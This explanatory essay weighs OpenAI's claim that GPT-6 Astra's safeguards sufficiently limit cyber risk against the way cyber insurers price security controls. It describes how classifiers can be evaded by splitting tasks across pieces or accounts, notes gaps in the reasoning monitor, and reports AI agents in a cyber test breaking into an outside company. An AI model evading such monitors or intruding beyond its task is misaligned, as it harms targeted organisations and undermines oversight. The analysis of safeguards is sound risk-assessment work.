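# How far to trust residual risk ratings for AI models with strong cyber capabilities

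## What a residual risk rating is, and what cyber insurers do

A residual risk rating is a judgement about how much danger remains once protective measures are in place. AI developers now make such judgements about models that can break into computer systems. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its release notice, *Safety overview* (2026), describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, explains that at this level, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

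OpenAI concedes that the capability is dangerous, so the dispute is about how much the safeguards reduce that danger and how anyone outside the company could tell. Cyber insurers routinely face a similar problem. A client asking for cover lists its security measures and expects a lower price for having them, and the insurer has to decide how much lower the price should be.

### Inherent and residual risk

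The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *inherent risk* as the risk an organisation faces when its management has done nothing aimed at changing it, and *residual risk* as the portion that remains after security measures. A downgrade is a reduction in a risk rating that a developer or an underwriter makes because safeguards are in place. It depends on two estimates, the size of the initial risk and the share that the safeguards remove, and an error in either carries through to the final rating.

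Both estimates have two parts of their own. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a NIST guide, define exposure to a risk as its likelihood multiplied by its impact. They give the same kind of risk twice, once in words and once in numbers. In words, a patient database is "at high risk" because hackers are targeting health systems and this one has many weaknesses. In numbers, the system holds about 12,000 records. A successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, would cost about $1.3 million if it destroyed the records and $2.5 million if it exposed them. The organisation puts the chance that a known criminal group will target it at 70%, and the chance that such an attack would succeed at 30%. The exposure follows:

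- chance of a successful attack: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21
- exposure if the attack destroys the data: 0.21 × $1.3 million = $273,000
- exposure if the attack discloses the data: 0.21 × $2.5 million = $525,000

The $273,000 exposure is an average over many organisations in the same position. Any one of them will lose either nothing or more than a million dollars. Unlike a rating of "high risk", the numbers can show how much a control would reduce the exposure. If the organisation adds multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and an attack's chance of success falls from 30% to 10%, the chance of a loss falls to 7% and the exposure falls to between $91,000 and $175,000. A sceptic can ask where the 10% came from, but would find it much harder to challenge a change from "high" to "medium".

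### What a word on a scale leaves out

A one-word rating combines likelihood and impact, so different combinations can get the same label. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion loss and a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million loss are very different risks, but both have an expected loss of $10 million. A safeguard that stops amateurs might remove most of the second risk and barely reduce the first. A reader could not tell which risk had fallen from a one-word rating of what remains.

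This is an old problem in risk analysis. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed the mathematics of tables that combine a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority level. He found that a typical table can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. Such tables can give the same label to risks of very different size, and two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways because they must judge what counts as "severe".

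Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox that compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the top frequency rating. The small spill has negligible severity, so its overall score is medium, while the large spill scores high. Yet the small spill adds up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the large one. Frequent small losses are easy to underrate in this way, which matters for any tool that makes minor attacks cheap to carry out.

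Word ratings can still be useful. Quinn and colleagues accept them when there is little data, and a developer may have good reason to doubt its own probabilities. A word is a fair summary when it is based on an actual estimate that others can inspect.

### What a cyber policy covers, and how the insurer earns or loses

A cyber insurance policy pays for losses from attacks and data breaches, up to a limit, in return for a premium. First-party cover pays the client's own costs, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says include recovering lost data, investigating the attack and making up for interrupted business. Third-party cover pays the legal fees, settlements or other liabilities the client owes when customers or partners are harmed. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission's *Cyber Insurance* recommends that businesses choose a policy that also covers attacks on their data while a vendor holds it.

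An insurer collects premiums before it knows what claims it will have to pay. Its basic measure is the loss ratio, which is the cost of claims divided by premiums over the same period. At a loss ratio of 50%, half of each premium dollar goes to claims, and the other half has to cover staff, brokers and other expenses before any profit. According to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, US-based insurers had about 4.37 million cyber policies in force in 2024 and took in $7.08 billion in premiums. They received nearly 50,000 claims, or roughly one for every 87 policies. Most of the claims closed ended without a payment (28,555, against 9,941 with one). Among the twenty largest groups, loss ratios ranged from about 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr.

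An insurer can lose business or money by giving its clients' controls too little credit or too much. Suppose it covers many organisations like the one with the patient database, and charges each $250,000 a year because it accepts that multi-factor authentication reduces the exposure to between $91,000 and $175,000. If the control works as assumed, the insurer makes money. If staff have switched it off or attackers can get round it, the true exposure is still $273,000 to $525,000, and the insurer loses money on the average policy. If the insurer instead gave no reduction for controls, careful clients would move to a rival that did, and it would keep the careless ones.

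The NAIC reports that underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, look favourably on investment in security. Evidence that the controls work is harder to interpret. The same report cites a 77% fall in average ransom payments among the US clients of Aon, an insurance broker, in 2024, and attributes it to both better controls and better negotiation. An underwriter would want to separate the two effects, because only the effect of better controls is a reason to charge a client less for having a firewall.

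### The safeguards around a model

An AI developer's counterpart to those controls is a set of safeguards, which have to hold back the exploits and zero-day discoveries a capable model can produce. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain unauthorised access. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainer does not know about, so no fix exists and installing updates does not help. In expert-led tests, Astra found zero-days in a well-protected browser and linked several steps into one attack. OpenAI reports that when the browser opened a single web file, the attack broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer underneath.

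Defenders want the same skill, since the person who finds a flaw first can also repair it. That is one reason developers leave the skill in the model. Another is that they do not know how to remove it well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, classes methods for removing dangerous knowledge as largely experimental in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers therefore use safeguards to restrict users' access to the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model's release, describes several layers of safeguards.

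The innermost safeguard is refusal training. The developer shows the model many examples of requests it should decline, such as an order to write ransomware, and rewards it for declining. This changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove what it knows, so a user can still get at that knowledge with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden tasks without redesign, and is more serious because an attacker can find it once and use it repeatedly. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type and aims to ensure that finding them takes a lot of time and resources.

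Classifiers, which are smaller programs outside the model, sort text or activity into permitted and forbidden. For Astra, a fast classifier checks every conversation for cyber or biological content and passes anything relevant to a second, slower model, which decides whether to block the response. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and pause the output if harmful content seems to be coming. An attacker can try to evade these classifiers by splitting a malicious task into innocent-looking pieces or by spreading the pieces over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum lists both among the known weaknesses of classifiers built on language models.

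Monitoring covers behavior over a longer period. Some of it is meant to detect users who probe repeatedly, and some of it tracks the model, which could cause damage no user asked for when it acts on its own. OpenAI's monitor reads Astra's written reasoning alongside its actions and can pause or end a task. However, it runs in parallel with the work, and the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

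The remaining layers, account enforcement and access limits, apply to users. OpenAI reviews users whose activity crosses a risk threshold and may restrict, suspend or ban them. It calls this a coarse tool because an honest security researcher and an attacker can send very similar requests. OpenAI also limits who can use which version of the model. Through a trusted access programme, vetted defenders can use a setting named Daybreak Blue, which has fewer cyber restrictions. In OpenAI's tests of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard setting and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For this kind of work, much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI admitting the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

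Developers test the layers by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards before real attackers do. OpenAI's testers replay old jailbreaks, vary them and run automated searches for new ones. They can often see the model's reasoning and internal policies, which an outsider would not. Red-teaming resembles the inspection an insurer might order of a client's network. It can show that someone broke through and how much effort that took, but not how many attackers will try after release or the cost when one succeeds, both of which are needed to calculate exposure.

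### Why the comparison is worth making

Insurers can get those missing numbers from the claims clients file after losses. Chubb, the largest cyber insurer in the US market, can sort its claims history by client size. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that, in Chubb's records to December 2025, the cost of a claim held steady for small and medium-sized firms, rose considerably for mid-sized companies and rose most steeply for large ones. Inspecting the clients' controls would not have revealed this pattern in advance.

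Insurers also pay for their mistakes. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, put the US cyber loss ratio for 2025 at 53%. This was the second annual rise in a row and the first figure above 50% since the wave of ransomware during the Covid pandemic. The AM Best analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the ransomware wave pushed prices up immediately. This time, prices have kept falling while losses rise. Bad results evidently don't force insurers to raise prices promptly when they are competing for clients, but the results do appear in the accounts, where shareholders, regulators and rivals can see them.

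A developer has much less evidence to work from than a cyber insurer. The disasters that OpenAI plans for include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. There are no past claims from which to estimate how often a safeguarded model contributes to such events. The Frontier Model Forum says its members mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, because direct estimates of risk are hard to make reliably. When a safeguard fails, the first loss falls on the attacker's target, such as a hospital or bank, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

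Some failures do become known. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a cyber test broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards it used in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is useful evidence about one route to harm, but a single case can't show how often such failures happen.

AI developers' risk ratings are also starting to matter to cyber insurers. In *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), the credit rating agency Fitch expects AI to make attacks more frequent and to expose flaws faster than defenders can repair them, at least in the near to medium term. If a developer overrates its safeguards, insurers will receive claims for some of the resulting losses.

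## Establish what the developer is claiming

OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not rate the remaining risk on a scale or give it a number. To test the statement, a reader needs to know what OpenAI counts as severe harm, which version of Astra it means, which attackers it has in mind and how much risk it would accept. Most of the answers are spread across the company's published documents.

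It also helps to know which type of claim the developer is making. A developer might say that safeguards have moved a model to a lower rating, which can be checked if there is a scale and someone tests the model with its safeguards on. It might say only that the new model is safer than the last one, which can be true of the safeguards even if the residual risk has grown. Suppose a new model triples the harm attackers could do without safeguards, and its safeguards let through half the share that the old ones did. The residual risk is then 50% higher, even though the safeguards are twice as good. Or the developer might say that the remaining risk is low enough for release, which outsiders can usefully dispute only if the developer has said what level of risk it would accept.

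### From a lower rating to a judgement of sufficiency

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), relied on risk ratings that mitigations could lower. OpenAI would score each model twice in every risk category, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The first score was for a version without mitigations, tuned to do as much harm as possible. Staff would then run the same evaluations on the version with mitigations to get the second score. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its second score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

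The document illustrates a downgrade with a made-up scorecard. An imaginary model can complete some online freelance jobs with help, which contributes to a "medium" rating for autonomy. Mitigations cut its success rate on those jobs to zero, and the rating falls to "low". A cyber model would have faced a similar test. "Medium" covered a model that made skilled attackers more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. "High" started when a model could develop valuable exploits against well-protected targets by itself. An outsider with access to the safeguarded model could have checked which description fitted.

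This approach had a weakness, because a capability test captures only some safeguards. Banning an account after a week of suspicious requests may prevent an attack, but it doesn't change the model's test score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly states that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in running the process.

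The two levels that remain, High and Critical, describe what a model can do, and safeguards do not change them. Astra was Critical before OpenAI added its safeguards and is still Critical now. OpenAI has not downgraded it, but has separately judged that the safeguards are sufficient, which permits release as a downgrade used to. Under the old rule, readers could check a downgrade against a described level, but the new rule gives them no such description to check this judgement against. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch made this complaint about the safeguards OpenAI requires against misuse at the High level, saying that the directions were fine but it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

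The 2025 text gives readers even less to check claims against for Critical models. It commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and let other work continue. Eleven days later, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported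 the same day that a rewrite was under way.

Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient "under our Preparedness Framework". Neither that announcement nor the summary of safeguards in Astra's system card sets out a Critical standard, so readers can learn a good deal about what OpenAI built without learning what specification it had to meet.

Astra's rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is easy to confuse with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

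### The evidence for the Critical rating

A residual risk judgement starts from the inherent risk, so the Critical rating needs checking too. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A hardened target has extra protections to make it difficult to break into.

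The first condition was stricter in 2023, when OpenAI required exploits "across all software projects", which no practical set of tests could have established. The newer wording makes the rating reachable, but does not specify how many systems count as "many".

Astra's most impressive score is weak evidence. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and a model earns credit for how far it gets towards a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but the flaws were already public and the model may have seen them in training. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited another published flaw that it remembered.

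OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out to it. Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, contains 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its own systems, and all but one of the flaws in it are zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

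The expert-led tests come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then monitored the run for safety without offering ideas. The model could direct up to 64 subagents, helper copies that work on parts of the problem. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain privileges it was not supposed to have.

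Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. In its FrontierCyber test, a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw allowed a person with no login to read and change any data in a widely used database system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

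That seems to conflict with OpenAI's own finding that Astra could break a hardened browser and operating system. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently. Their test conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and many hours, while Irregular's test environments had no connection to the public internet. OpenAI reports both results in the system card without reconciling them. Two successes on hardened systems are also weak evidence for "many", although the zero-days from Irregular's tests show that Astra's skill extends well beyond two products.

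OpenAI still had good reason to choose the higher rating. It treats every capability test as a lower bound, since attackers may find better ways of using the model than testers did. That caution is sensible when deciding how much protection to build, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how much the safeguards achieved. If Astra could not break most hardened systems, some of the harm that its safeguards appear to prevent would not have happened even without them.

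There is also evidence for the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. On Irregular's test of long offensive tasks, Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%. Stronger evidence came three months after the release from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April 2026, the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier simulation, of a small and weakly defended company network.

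The Zero Energy test was easier for the models than a real company's network would be. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Despite the easier conditions, this result and the earlier tests together make the Critical rating hard to dismiss.

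### Which Astra

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure inherent risk but doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do. A test of the public version would, in turn, be weak evidence of what a vetted user, or a thief using that user's account, could do.

The name Astra covers several configurations: the model with its cyber safeguards off, a setting for vetted defenders called Daybreak Blue, and the standard public setting. OpenAI also applies a more restrictive setting to accounts it considers high-risk, in which the model refuses most work that could serve either attack or defence. Results from different configurations can appear close together. In its announcement of the Critical rating, OpenAI discusses Astra's exploit scores and then notes that they reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration".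 A reader who missed that line could easily assume the scores describe the publicly available model.

Protection also depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model does not cover its Chat Completions programming interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitor still checks certain requests but cannot pause the task automatically, because it cannot link those requests into one conversation. A claim about "Astra's safeguards" therefore applies only to a particular setting on a particular product.

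Anthropic makes this distinction easier to see by using two names. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cyber safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Both have the same inherent risk, but a statement about Fable's residual risk can't be applied to Mythos. An overall residual risk figure for the model would need to count both groups of users.

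The version number also matters. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, in September 2026, it rated the model High for cyber capability and gave it the safeguards designed for GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2 Sol followed less than two months later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. By mid-November, anyone relying on a September assessment of "Sol" would have the wrong capability level and would need to check again which safeguards the new version had.

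### Which harm, and from whom

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack on the patient database in the first section would cost at most $2.5 million, and it would take 40,000 attacks of that size to reach $100 billion. OpenAI's safeguards also address lesser harms, and its policies forbid malicious hacking of any size. But the claim that justified Astra's release is about severe harm, and it could be correct even if thousands of hospitals and small businesses suffered attacks that the model had made cheaper. Cyber insurers would cover the losses from many of those attacks.

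OpenAI does not apply this threshold very consistently. One of the disasters it uses to plan Astra's safeguards is an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could fall far short of hundreds of billions. Planning for smaller disasters than the definition requires is prudent, but it leaves readers unsure which threshold OpenAI had in mind when it called the risk sufficiently minimized.

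The claim also covers only hardened targets. OpenAI says the safeguards must stop malicious users from turning Astra's critical capabilities into exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or into complete attacks on hardened targets. This leaves out targets such as a clinic running an old, unpatched server. An attacker could break into that server without finding an unknown flaw, and a model much weaker than Astra might be enough to help.

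OpenAI considers a wider range of attackers, including well-resourced groups and smaller operations, and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that each would need. It assesses whole campaigns as well as single answers, and includes attackers who have taken over a trusted user's account. It does not publish separate conclusions for these groups, even though a safeguard that stops a lone criminal might only delay a government agency.

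OpenAI also plans for attacks by Astra itself, in which the model gains substantial unauthorised access, evades security controls or acts against a live outside target with no malicious user involved. Refusal training and account bans are aimed at malicious users and would do little here, so OpenAI relies on monitoring and on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developer intends). This part of the claim also applies inside the company, because a model can do this kind of damage during training, before it has any customers.

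### Compared with what

Much of the good news in Astra's documents is comparative. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. These facts are useful for judging safeguards and alignment, but they don't show that Astra poses less risk than its predecessor, because Astra is also far better at hacking. In Irregular's tests alone, it solved two and a half times as many challenges.

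OpenAI uses a different comparison to choose which risks to track. A harm qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools and resources of about 2021 and without frontier AI. This is a reasonable way to decide which dangers deserve attention, but it would greatly overstate what Astra adds, because attackers in 2026 already have other AI systems. The relevant measure is Astra's uplift over those systems. The Zero Energy result gives some idea of that uplift, because Astra completed a task that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

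OpenAI takes other companies' models into account when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that recommends whether to release a model, has to consider the model's capability, the harms it could lead to, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the baseline risk from comparable models that other developers have already deployed. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision. The group could therefore reach a different answer about the same model and safeguards after a competitor releases a comparable model.

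The framework also has a clause on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what is already there. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. When it announced the policy, OpenAI presented this clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

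There is a fair argument for the clause. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict limits on Astra would prevent few attacks and would still slow down the defenders who use it. But the baseline can rise each time someone uses this argument. Each new release might add little risk, and the total could still become very large. A promise to be more protective than a rival is also weak if the rival has almost no protection.

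OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly any use of the clause, so readers can assume that the Astra claim does not rely on it. They would need to check again for each new model.

### The assessment readers don't see

OpenAI explicitly assesses residual risk. Before a model that has crossed a threshold can be released, staff compile a Safeguards Report for the advisory group. According to OpenAI, the report should list the ways severe harm could occur and match each to particular safeguards. It should also describe how well those safeguards work, assess "the residual risk of severe harm", and note any important limitations. For every safeguard, staff are supposed to choose how to measure its effectiveness and set a threshold it has to reach.

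This is close to what an outside reviewer would want, but the public gets only a summary of it in the system card. OpenAI says the full report contains details unsuitable for disclosure, including information that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the particulars of a jailbreak or the rules of a classifier, but a much weaker one for withholding the conclusion, because an attacker would learn little from reading that OpenAI put the annual chance of severe harm at one in a thousand, or one in a million. The summary gives no such probability, no expected loss, and no limit on acceptable risk.

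Other developers' frameworks don't fill this gap with numbers either, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's account that its members set thresholds mostly by capability. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework starts from "critical capability levels" and requires a reasoned case that the mitigations are adequate before release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of early 2025 is closer to OpenAI's original method. It considers the risk that remains after mitigations, and a model rated high has to come down to moderate before Meta will release it. A reader can at least recognise that downgrade, but "moderate" is still a word on a scale, with the drawbacks that Cox found in such scales, and it can't be converted into a loss.

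So the developers' published claims provide only part of an estimate, and someone else has to find the rest. The table sets out the main claims about OpenAI's models in this form.

| Claim | Scope | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023: a model may be released if it scores "medium" or below after mitigation | A lower rating, based on tests of the model with mitigations in place | How to give credit for safeguards that a capability test does not capture, such as account bans |
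| OpenAI: Astra is Critical for cyber capability | Inherent risk, judged from tests of what the model can do | How many hardened systems count as "many", and why Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| AI Security Institute: both Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run | A simulated network, with the models' cyber safeguards off | How the models would fare with safeguards on, or against defenders who respond |
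| OpenAI: Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol | A relative improvement in one safeguard | Whether residual risk fell, given how much more capable Astra is |
| OpenAI: Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | A judgement of sufficiency, covering malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model | The probability of severe harm, the expected loss, the acceptable limit, and the toll of smaller attacks |
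| OpenAI: safeguards may be adjusted if a rival releases a comparable system without them | High and Critical models from other developers | How far protection could fall, and what counts as a meaningful increase in overall risk |
| EconoTimes: OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyber capability | Inherent risk of the November 2026 models | How much of that risk their safeguards remove |

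## Estimate loss after controls as an insurer does

OpenAI released Astra without publishing a probability of severe harm. A cyber insurer can't leave that number out so easily, because every policy needs a price and the price has to cover what clients are likely to lose. Insurers multiply likelihood by impact, as in the patient database example, but call the two parts frequency and severity:

expected loss = frequency × severity

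Frequency here is the chance of a claim in a year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. A hypothetical client with a 4% chance of a claim and an average claim of $1.2 million has an expected loss of 0.04 × $1.2 million, or $48,000 a year. A control can lower the expected loss by making claims less frequent or less costly. An insurer that gives credit for a control should know whether it expects the control to reduce frequency or severity, and by how much.

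Even the 4% is uncertain. The NAIC's count of one claim for every 87 policies in 2024 implies a frequency of 1.1%. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses 1.5% for data breaches at information firms, taken from an analysis of 12,000 cyber incidents. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, 9.6% of organisations made a claim or gave notice of a possible one in the year to November 2021. With an average claim of $1.2 million, these rates would give expected losses of about $13,800, $18,000 and $115,200. The rates don't contradict one another, because they count different events at different kinds of organisation. But an insurer that used the wrong one could misjudge its expected loss by a factor of eight, even before accounting for controls.

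### From a base rate to a premium

Many US insurers have to file their pricing formulas with state regulators, which makes the formulas public. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, and found 69 distinct rate schedules. Nineteen used a flat rate, and a few of those adjusted it for a basic hazard group. The other 50 adjusted a base rate for factors such as industry, claims history and the amount of cover, and 39 of those also used questions about the client's security.

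A flat rate follows from the formula. In one example from Romanosky and colleagues' presentation of the research, the insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, of which 65% covered the expected loss and 35% was a "profit load". Every small business that bought this cover paid the same price, however careful it was.

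For larger clients, the insurer looks up a base rate by size and multiplies it by several factors. The table shows this calculation for an invented healthcare company with $200 million in assets. The factors are real ones from the presentation, though they may come from different insurers. Any factor not shown is set to 1.

| Step | Factor | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for assets of $100 million to $250 million | | $7,000 |
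| Industry: healthcare | 1.20 | $8,400 |
| Limit of $5 million instead of $1 million | 2.987 | $25,091 |
| Good answers about security policy | 0.85 | $21,327 |

The last row is a control credit, the reduction an insurer gives for a security measure. The worst answers would have raised the factor to as much as 1.20 and the premium to $30,109. The choice of limit affects the premium more. Five times as much cover costs about three times as much, because relatively few claims are large enough to use the extra.

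The sources of the numbers in the filings are much less reassuring. In fifty-six filings, insurers explained their reasoning to the regulator. Some had studied their competitors' rates and added their own judgement. One could not use its own claims because it had not had any in three years. Another used the loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage things like pension plans, reasoning that the two products had similar limits.

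Insurers now have far more claims to learn from, but *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) concludes that they still struggle to distinguish precisely between safer and riskier clients.

### What the insurer knows about the client

The security factor in the table depends on two questions from a California filing: whether the client has an information security policy, and whether it reviews that policy at least once a year. The factor is 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers are yes and 1.10 to 1.20 if both are no. Neither answer shows whether anyone follows the policy. The questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues read also mostly asked whether security policies existed, not what was in them. The median questionnaire had 26 questions, and few insurers asked much about the client's computer systems.

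Participants in the 2020 study *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* said insurers gather little or no data between writing a policy and renewing it, typically 12 months later. Some checked only whether the client had changed its business or made a claim. A client could switch off a control in the second month and keep the discount for it until renewal. The client might also have given false answers from the start.

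An outside scan can check some of what the client says. Automated tools search the client's internet-facing systems for open ports, known flaws and signs of infection, and specialist vendors turn the results into a score. The scan can't show how the client has set up its internal network or whether its plans for keeping the business running would work.

In Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen describes a test of how far insurers use these scores, based on US data from one of the largest brokers, mainly for 2021 and 2022. Clients' answers to a questionnaire helped to predict which of them got cover. The outside scores did not, and they made no meaningful difference to premiums, although earlier work had found them useful for predicting incidents. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover, particularly for large firms. They may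 have had good reasons to make little use of the scores, since usually only large insurers can get them, and vendors sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes them less useful for prediction. Still, the test suggests that a low premium in those years was weak evidence of good security.

### Deductible, limit and shared events

The $48,000 is the client's whole expected loss, and the insurer pays only part of it. The client bears each loss up to the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest until its payment reaches the limit. Coalition's *Cyber insurance and Data*, which explains the pricing model of a cyber insurer, gives the method for averaging over losses of every size. If d is the deductible, l is the limit and f(x) describes how likely a loss of size x is, the average payment on an incident is:

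∫ (x − d) f(x) dx, from d to d + l, plus l × ∫ f(x) dx, from d + l upwards

The first part covers losses between the deductible and the point where the payout reaches the limit. The second covers larger losses, for which the insurer pays the full limit.

A simpler version with three sizes of loss shows the effect. Suppose that 80% of the client's incidents cost $250,000, 15% cost $2 million and 5% cost $14 million, which still averages $1.2 million. With a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million, the insurer's average payment has three parts:

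- small incidents: 0.80 × $150,000 = $120,000
- medium incidents: 0.15 × $1.9 million = $285,000
- large incidents: 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000

The total is $655,000, and with a 4% yearly chance of an incident, the insurer's expected payment is $26,200 a year. The client keeps the other $21,800 of expected loss, $18,000 of which comes from the rare $14 million incident. Because the policy limits its payment, the insurer can sell it without knowing how bad the worst case would be. A developer that claims to have minimized the risk of severe harm can't rely on such a limit, because its claim is about the worst cases.

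The example also shows why the average loss matters more than the median. The invented client's median loss is $250,000, and multiplying that by 4% would give an expected loss of $10,000 instead of $48,000. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* uses a median loss of $170,000 in its model.

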